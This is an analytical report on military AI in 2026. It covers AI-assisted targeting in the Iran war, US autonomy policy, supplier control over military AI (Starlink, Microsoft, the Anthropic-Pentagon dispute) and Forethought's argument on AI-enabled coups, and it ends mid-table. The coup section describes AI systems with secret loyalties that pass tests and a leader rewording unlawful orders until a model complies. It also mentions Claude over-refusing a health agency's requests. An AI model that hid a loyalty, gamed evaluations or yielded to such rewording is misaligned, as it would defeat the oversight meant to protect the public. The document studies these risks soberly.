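*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the US military used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Several sources familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that AI tools had sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders. One of the tools was Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Another was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which identifies possible targets and passes them to officers for a decision. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff had previously done this work by hand in eight or nine separate systems.

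In the first hours of the war, an American missile hit a girls' elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports of the death toll range from an estimated 120 children to nearly 200 children and teachers. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed. The Pentagon opened an investigation, and some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI had been partly at fault.

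There is no public evidence that AI contributed to the strike, but nobody has ruled it out. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) writes that most of the blame so far has gone to human error, and sees the strike as an example of what happens when people act quickly on faulty intelligence. AI could have contributed in several ways.

| Possible role of AI | What would have gone wrong | Evidence that would settle it |
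|---|---|---|
| Software proposed the building | It mistook a school for part of the base | The system's record of where the target came from |
| Software passed on an old target | Nobody had updated the entry after the building's use changed | The date and source of the entry |
| Software sped up the whole campaign | Officers had too little time to check a target that people had chosen | The time between proposal and approval |
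| None | People made the mistake without it | A full record of the strike that shows no AI tool |

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. This would be true in all four cases as long as an officer approved the strike, so it doesn't answer the Democrats' question.

One American senator seems to have known less than the journalists did. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes her as saying there was "no reason to believe" that AI had any part in targeting during the war, though she wanted to know for certain. Mehr is an Iranian agency with an interest in embarrassing Washington, but the quotation doesn't especially help Iran's case. Lyngaas's sources contradict her about the war as a whole, but not about Minab.

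### Ukrainian units and their own software

Large organisations supplied the software used in Gaza and Iran, but many Ukrainian units choose their own. The defence ministry gives brigades money to buy drones directly, and soldiers rebuild them in workshops near the front, changing the radio frequencies and installing new software. They have to work quickly because Russian jamming can make a good drone useless within weeks, long before a ministry could test and approve a replacement.

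Ukrainian companies sell these units add-on modules that keep a drone on its target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. The pilot picks the target on his screen, and the module steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that such guidance could raise the drones' hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The prospect of such a gain gives commanders little reason to wait for permission.

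A drone that follows a target the pilot has chosen isn't an autonomous weapon. It could become one if a unit installed software that looked for targets by itself, though it might look the same from outside. The crew in the drone squadron described at the start had the means to enable the weapon but could not rewrite the program that guided it, while a Ukrainian workshop may be able to do both.

The government has kept some influence by rewarding results. Units upload video of their strikes, receive points for confirmed hits and spend the points on more equipment in an online market. In 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who ran the scheme, said the government had doubled the reward for killing a Russian soldier from 6 points to 12. He could change what pilots across the army aimed at without giving an order or knowing what software they used. The videos also showed him what they had hit,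 although a unit has no reason to upload its mistakes.

Ukraine's leaders can also keep tight control of an operation when they want to. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, the country's security service smuggled drones into Russia and attacked airfields far from the front. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the drones could adjust their course after losing the radio link and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, but operators still selected the final target groups by hand.

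### What the American directive requires

The best-known written policy on autonomy in weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive divides weapons into three kinds.

| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | What the operator does after launch |
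|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, who picks a target or a "specific target group" | May do nothing more |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watches and can stop it |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Does not need to intervene |

According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the 2012 version of the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people believe the directive does. The 2012 version also exempted cyber weapons altogether. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the revision did not prohibit any particular weapon.

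Instead, a new autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials unless it is exempt. Under the 2023 version, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before development begins and again before the forces receive the weapon. According to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026), weapons must also work as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow an operator to end an attack, and withstand enemy attempts to manipulate them.

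This review gives civilians a real say over which autonomous weapons the armed forces get, but much less control over target lists. If a system like Lavender proposes a name, an officer approves it and a crew bombs the house, a person has selected the target, so the bomb counts as an ordinary weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore argues that the Pentagon should treat software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

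Even for drones, whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on a setting. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, so design and standard procedure keep a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. A coded lock could protect that setting better than a written procedure, but the experience with Minuteman suggests that the protection depends on who has the code.

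### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined the phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to react within seconds, so requiring sailors to approve every shot could let a missile through.

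The flexibility is a drawback when there is more time. The phrase doesn't specify how long an officer must look at a target, what evidence he must see, how many targets one approval may cover, or how long the approval lasts. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it isn't clear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that seem to have been part of that formation, or whether he is responsible if one of them turns out to be an ambulance.

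A Senate defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks unless people exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it too leaves the phrase undefined, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

In April 2026 the military revised a different document, its doctrine on how the services choose targets together, without announcing the change. Bloomberg News later obtained the text, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but a new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied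 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That can be true now without contradicting the chapter, which is about the future.

Monitoring is harder than approving because the person has to notice a problem and act before the machine does harm. Hehir mentions a US Navy test in which a drone was out of human control for only three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize.

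President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is "controllable", which it defines as being able to be monitored and corrected. A weapon could meet that definition without anyone approving its targets. A week after the signing, Gallego wrote to ask how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire under a hurried revision, including friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline or what any new version contains.

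### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). In April he had told Congress that it would be a "sub-unified command", as Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports. A sub-unified command belongs to an existing combatant command, whose head answers directly to the defense secretary. The new plan would therefore put one fewer general between civilian leaders and the people who run autonomous weapons than the April plan would have.

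The command does not exist yet. On the day of his speech, Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, an office that has until 1 October 2027 to prepare for it. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a small Pentagon organisation, led by Owen West, that will coordinate spending and purchases but not command troops. Two months later, its leaders set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service is also to create its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

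The president can create a combatant command under existing law as long as he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. Hegseth also wants the command to have its own budget and purchasing powers, like Special Operations Command, and Congress may need to pass a law for that.

These plans don't specify who would direct the weapons in a war. Special Operations Command trains and equips forces that regional commanders usually direct in the field. If the new command worked the same way, the general in charge of a war in the Gulf would decide when to launch a swarm, but another general's staff would have chosen its software and perhaps its thresholds. The first official with authority over both generals would be the defense secretary. He could settle a disagreement between them, but he might never hear about a setting that suited them both.

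### Is an officer's approval enough?

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions shaped by AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) explains that a person formally in the loop has real control only if they can understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the result. People also tend to trust a computer's recommendation more than they should. This tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, is especially likely to affect an officer with 20 seconds to decide and a long list of targets.

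Governments have a political reason to keep an officer in the loop even if he has little influence. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in all nine. If a person approves each strike, even briefly, a minister can say that the military isn't using fully autonomous lethal force.

Defenders of the software reply that it helps people judge. Stanley said that the Pentagon's planned network of AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own) would give commanders better information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". They have a point, because people make mistakes when they copy information between systems, and a single shared system might have prevented the mix-up at Minot.

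Some military writers would give software more freedom. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants commanders to treat AI agents as subordinates, test them on real missions and then let them act within their commander's intent, even when the commander is out of reach. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) makes a more academic case for the same shift. Western armies already practise "mission command", in which a leader sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk and trusts subordinates with the rest. On this view, a commander who supervised a machine's every move would be micromanaging it.

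Commanders trust human subordinates partly for reasons that don't apply to machines. Under Feaver's formula, a captain has a reason to behave because he can lose his career for abusing his freedom, but no penalty deters a program. Nichols accepts that AI agents can't be held accountable and concludes that commanders must take responsibility for all the risk. But a commander can only take responsibility for a risk he understands, and AI abilities are unpredictably uneven. Nichols cites tests in which an advanced model solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. An officer who passed the harder test would almost certainly pass the easier one.

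Much of the disagreement is about workload. An officer who receives ten proposals a day, with the intelligence behind each, may well judge better with the software than without it. If someone lowers the threshold for proposing a target and he receives 1,000 a day, his judgement is worth much less, even though his job description is the same. An assurance that a human decides is therefore of little use without the number of targets and the time spent on each.

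### What the records could show

Software could provide those numbers. A system can automatically record each score, each change of threshold and how long an officer had a target open before approving it. A minister could then learn within a day that a unit had multiplied its target list by ten, without sending an inspector or interrupting the unit's work. Leaders have rarely had such a good way to monitor units. In Feaver's formula, it would raise the chance of detection and reduce the effort of monitoring.

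Such records are useful only if someone requires, keeps and reads them. Hehir reports that when critics asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-assisted American strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 require development teams to record which AI models and versions they used to write or test software. Those records help to trace faults in the code, but they would not show whether a staff officer had changed a threshold.

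Records can mislead, too. If leaders punish units for 20-second approvals, officers can leave each name on the screen for two minutes without thinking about it any longer than before. The unit may also control the records of its own conduct, as the wing at Udorn did. Laird apparently preferred not to know what Lavelle was doing, and a leader with that preference can leave the records unread.

An audit published on 14 October 2026 suggests that the Pentagon is not ready to use such records well. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone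 would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. The Pentagon's guidelines encourage such monitoring but are not binding. The division that helps staff apply the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had three by February 2026.

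## What control do the suppliers of military AI keep?

Private companies built the AI tools that American officers reportedly used to find targets in Iran. A company that sells rifles to an army has no say in where soldiers point them, but a company that runs software for an army on its own computers can see some of how the army uses it, change it overnight or switch it off.

### Five levers

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how suppliers can influence military decisions without being in the chain of command. They can restrict what the software will do, change it through updates, threaten to withdraw it, or keep the only records of how it works. Staff also get used to one supplier's product and plan around its capabilities and limits. Any of this can happen without bad intentions on the supplier's part.

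After a sale, a supplier may have five levers, and most of them depend on a connection to the customer.

| Lever | On a service the supplier runs | On a disconnected network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that forbid some uses | Supplier may notice a breach and act on it | Still binding, but the supplier can't see a breach |
| Refusals trained into the model | Work | Work, because they are part of the model |
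| Hosting | Supplier can monitor and block use | Passes to whoever runs the network |
| Updates | Supplier can change the software at any time | Take effect only if the customer installs them |
| Cutting off service | Immediate | Supplier can withhold new versions, but the old one keeps running |

A classified network isn't always disconnected. A cloud company may run it, and an AI company can keep some control if its own staff and filters are part of the service.

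The best public evidence on a classified system comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security work. Once it is deployed, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read what users type. A safeguard gives each request a risk score, but it can't block requests, and Anthropic can't see the scores. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

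Anthropic therefore had almost no way to find out whether the military broke its terms, so by Feaver's formula even a strict contract would deter very little. A clause can still have an effect because the military's own lawyers may tell a unit that a planned use would breach it.

Trained refusals work even if no one detects a breach, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests the problem was deliberate.

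### Starlink in Ukraine

The satellite internet service Starlink gave its owner, Elon Musk's SpaceX, much more direct control. Ukrainian forces came to depend on Starlink after Russia's invasion in February 2022, and SpaceX decided where its terminals could connect.

In his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea while Ukrainian sea drones were heading to attack the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk later added that American sanctions on Crimea barred him from activating the service without government approval, and that he would have activated it if President Biden had ordered him to.

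A second account concerns the Kherson region, where Ukraine was retaking territory in late September 2022. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered coverage cut there and in other areas, citing three people familiar with the order. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service, leaving Ukrainian troops out of contact with each other and with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong.

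The Crimea dispute is largely settled, because Isaacson had no reason to withdraw a dramatic story unless he thought it was wrong. The Kherson account is less certain because its sources are anonymous, but Musk's correction about Crimea doesn't refute it. Refusing to extend a service is also different from withdrawing it from soldiers during a battle.

In both accounts, Ukrainian commanders believed they had communications, but a foreign businessman could deny them. According to Isaacson, the minister Mykhailo Fedorov had to appeal to Musk by text message during the Crimea operation. Fedorov had no formal authority over the equipment that mattered. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which at least gave the service a government customer with agreed terms.

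### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Musk knew roughly what the Ukrainians wanted to do with his satellites, but Microsoft's executives say they did not know what an Israeli intelligence unit was doing with their cloud.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure service, largely in the Netherlands. The project followed a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to the Guardian, leaked company records showed that Nadella supported moving large amounts of the unit's sensitive data to Azure. Microsoft said Nadella had attended only briefly and did not know what the data would be.

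In May 2025, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It ordered a second review after the August article. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the second review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, which the company had held all along, and did not look at the customer's files.

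Nadella may have been telling the truth. The Guardian also reported that executives suspected some employees in Israel of withholding some of what they knew about the unit's work. If the executives were right, Microsoft's leaders had the same problem as ministers whose armed forces don't tell them everything.

There is much less evidence about what Israeli ministers knew. No public document shows that any minister approved storing the calls or asked about it. After the August article, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had stored or processed data for it. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found seven weeks later.

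The cut-off probably had little effect on the unit, because a supplier that has to investigate before it acts gives the customer time to leave. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, apparently planning to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft kept selling other services to the Israeli military.

### What Anthropic refused

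American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence when the Pentagon told the company that autumn to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

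Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack people without human involvement, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

The two men met on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide it without the restrictions.

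Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that some uses were beyond what AI could do safely and reliably. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced the designation, which he made formal on 3 March. He also barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

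The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want to develop weapons that operated without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about who could set the limits and whether the department could change its mind later.

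Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. This looked to Michael like a demand for approval rights, and an officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for such a call. But Anthropic was offering to allow exceptions to a fixed rule, and the court found no evidence that it had sought any other part in military decisions.

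### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 statute on defence purchases | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
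| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin relied partly on the government's changing account of the danger. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off around a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk from updates. The government eventually argued that the company might "poison" a future version. Her order also quotes an email about a new contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation: "I think we are very close here."

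The appeals court thought the control Anthropic had before delivery was enough to justify excluding it from the Department of War's supply chain. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied on Claude's refusals at a civilian agency and on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a planned operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law also required malicious intent.

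The majority was right that training gives a supplier influence that lasts after delivery, but its evidence about Anthropic was thin. The refusals involved the commercial model, and Anthropic had fixed them. In the California record, the objection was a comment by an unnamed executive to another contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The majority's reasoning would also apply to any other AI company. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other such models.

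In its critical analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. It could if the law covers any supplier that might limit what the military can do.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court has overturned three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear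 this case. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He claimed that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The court record doesn't support his claim of such broad prohibitions, because only two restrictions remained by the end of the negotiations.

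### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. The excerpts it published allow the system to be used for all lawful purposes, but bar it from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances.

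OpenAI relies more on hosting its models and having them refuse requests, while Anthropic relied on a contractual prohibition it could not enforce. If OpenAI really controls the filters, it could have more practical control than Anthropic had, even though its contract seems more permissive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a message to his staff. The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract is also weaker than it looks, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

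Musk's AI company, xAI, reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard in February. According to The Information, a technology news site, Google signed a classified agreement in April for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly describes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight as unintended uses, but gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much these companies can enforce.

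### A veto or a refusal to sell

Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. A company might also change its limits because of a new owner, a foreign market or a quarrel with the government. If its software blocks a request during a battle, soldiers may die because of a choice no elected official made.

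On the other side, a company that knows how its product fails may reasonably decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe, as an engineer may refuse to certify a bridge. It may also refuse to help with something it thinks is unlawful, or that the law does not yet cover. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Judge Lin noted that the department was free to choose one. A government that punishes a company for refusing, instead of buying elsewhere, makes it harder for any supplier to report a problem.

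The two positions conflict less if the limit is clear before the sale and the supplier can't interfere afterwards. A commander can plan around a known limit, but not around the chance that the supplier will switch the tool off during an attack. By this test, Musk's reported order in Kherson was much closer to a veto than Anthropic's two prohibitions were.

A customer that already depends on a product can't easily switch suppliers. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's Claude, and according to Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, the military used it in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Anthropic's refusal put pressure on the Pentagon even though the company never changed the software.

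### Who gains control when a supplier leaves?

Wei and Shu want governments to keep control over how an AI system contributes to decisions, even if a company built the model. They call this decision sovereignty. They would treat each model as a replaceable part and keep rules, records and final approval in a separate layer that the state owns. Their argument is conceptual and promotes their own design, which they have not tested publicly. Still, the design would address dependence on suppliers, because a government that can change models in a day has little to fear from any one company.

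However, their definition gives this control to "a state or authorized military institution", and these can be very different groups of people. The first two columns below summarise their six elements. The third is an inference about who would hold each one in an ordinary armed force if the supplier had no say and ministers made no special arrangements.

| Element | What it covers | Likely holder |
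|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | Minister, through general rules |
| Routing | Which model handles which task | Technical staff |
| Version | When to upgrade or go back to an older model | Technical staff |
| Constraint | What the system refuses and when it asks for review | The unit or its command |
| Audit | What the system records and who can read it | The unit or its command |
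| Action | Final approval | An officer |

Hegseth, a civilian, did gain something from the dispute, because his January order replaced each company's restrictions with one rule he had chosen. But military lawyers and the officers they advise will mostly be the ones who interpret "lawful" in each case. A staff officer who sets a targeting threshold has more freedom under such a rule than under a specific prohibition.

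No outside company had any say in a Minuteman launch, but the crews had the code to the missiles' locks. A similar problem could arise if the Pentagon replaces a supplier's filters with its own, because the unit that configures them may also be the one that finds them inconvenient.

Removing a supplier can even leave ministers knowing less. Microsoft's accounts and emails contained evidence about Unit 8200 from outside the unit, and an Israeli minister could in principle have asked for it. When an armed force runs a model on its own computers, ministers have only the records the force chooses to keep.

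## Would AI forces obey an unlawful order?

An armed force that runs AI on its own computers can decide which requests the software refuses. For now, an officer approves most strikes and a crew fires, so they can still object to an unlawful order that the software accepts. If machines replaced the officer and the crew, they would carry out an unlawful order unless someone had built them to refuse it.

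Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI forces could let one person, or a very small group, seize power even in an established democracy. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

### How one person could do without an army

Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse, which spreads power across society. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader whose machines could replace all these people would no longer need anyone's consent. He could get such machines by having AI built to be loyal to him, openly or in secret, or by having exclusive access to advanced AI.

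An AI system has singular loyalty when it is openly built to obey one person or small group. Forethought imagines a country that buys robot soldiers during a tense standoff with a rival. The head of state is commander-in-chief, so he has a legitimate reason to insist that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out some illegal orders, even though nobody has planned a coup.

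An AI system with a secret loyalty obeys one person and hides this from everyone else. The head of an AI company could order systems that already obey him to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. One of these systems might eventually run military equipment. The army would test the system it bought, but the system could have learned to behave well in tests long before the sale.

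If a few company executives or officials had exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy, they could hack the army's autonomous weapons or secretly build their own. Building their own would work even if the army had no autonomous weapons.

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far | Assumption about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing power takes many people's cooperation | Officers' reluctance weakened the 1991 coup in Moscow | Very little |
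| AI can replace those people | Software already does part of the work of targeting | AI surpasses the best human experts, and robots can do a soldier's job |
| Armed forces will deploy such machines widely | States compete, and the Pentagon plans a command for autonomous warfare | Competition overcomes the caution of generals |
| The machines will obey one person | Military AI now follows instructions and leaves legal judgement to its operators | Designers don't put the law above the leader |
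| Nobody will find a hidden loyalty | Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it | Developers can hide a loyalty better than auditors can find it |
| A few people will have much better AI than everyone else | Only a few companies build the most advanced models | One company or government gets far ahead and keeps its best systems to itself |

Only the first step rests mainly on historical evidence. Forethought acknowledges that all three routes need AI much more capable than anything available in April 2025, and that the deceptive behavior researchers had trained into models by then was basic and easy to discover.

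If armies ever use robot soldiers, singular loyalty seems more likely than secret loyalty. A head of state can use his formal authority to ask openly for singular loyalty, whereas a company executive who wanted secret loyalty would have to deceive the army, its auditors and probably his own staff. Singular loyalty is also easier to prevent, because legislators can see it and object.

### The arithmetic of refusal

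Suppose an order needs 20 units, and each refuses with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent

If all 20 units run the same AI model, and it has the same 10 per cent chance of refusing as each soldier, they all obey or all refuse, so the chance of full compliance is 90 per cent. On average, two in 20 refuse in both cases. But soldiers refuse independently, so about 88 per cent of unlawful orders given to 20 soldiers would meet at least one refusal, compared with 10 per cent of those given to the machines.

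The leader gains from having one model run every unit only if he needs nearly all of them to obey. If any 16 of the 20 units are enough, soldiers who decide independently would give him that many about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the model. Forethought itself notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, and soldiers who rarely refuse would do little to stop a coup of that kind.

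When most soldiers would reject an order to carry out a coup, replacing them with copies of one model makes the coup more likely to succeed. If the coup needs at least 16 of 20 units and each refuses with probability 0.9, the chance of success is practically zero when the units decide independently. It is 10 per cent when they all run the same model and so obey or refuse together.

Soldiers also watch one another, so their refusals aren't independent. Suppose that whenever a unit obeys, the next unit's chance of refusing falls by half, from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025 and so on. The chance that all 20 comply is then

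0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81 per cent

This is close to the figure for the machines. An early refusal can spread in the same way, as it did among the commanders who abandoned Tunisia's president in 2011. A human army can therefore behave almost as uniformly as one model, and its behavior depends heavily on what the first few units do.

Copies of a model may also differ more than this calculation assumes. Many models choose their answers partly at random, and 20 machines in different streets would receive different information. The chance that all 20 would obey could therefore be anywhere between 12 and 90 per cent.

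A leader with a copy of the model can test an unlawful order on it in private, as often as he likes, whereas asking a colonel whether he would fire on parliament gives the plot away. Suppose the model refuses 90 per cent of the time and the leader tries 20 different wordings. If the results are independent, the chance that every wording fails is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, so he has an 88 per cent chance of finding one that works, which he can then send to every unit.

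In practice the results would not be independent, because a model that refuses one wording tends to refuse similar ones. But he could use AI to improve each attempt. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that get military systems to support a coup.

### Three rules a machine could follow

Designers could program an autonomous weapon to obey the chain of command, to obey the law even when its superiors order otherwise, or to refuse a short list of acts.

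| Rule | Who writes it | Who can change it | What happens when the machine misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
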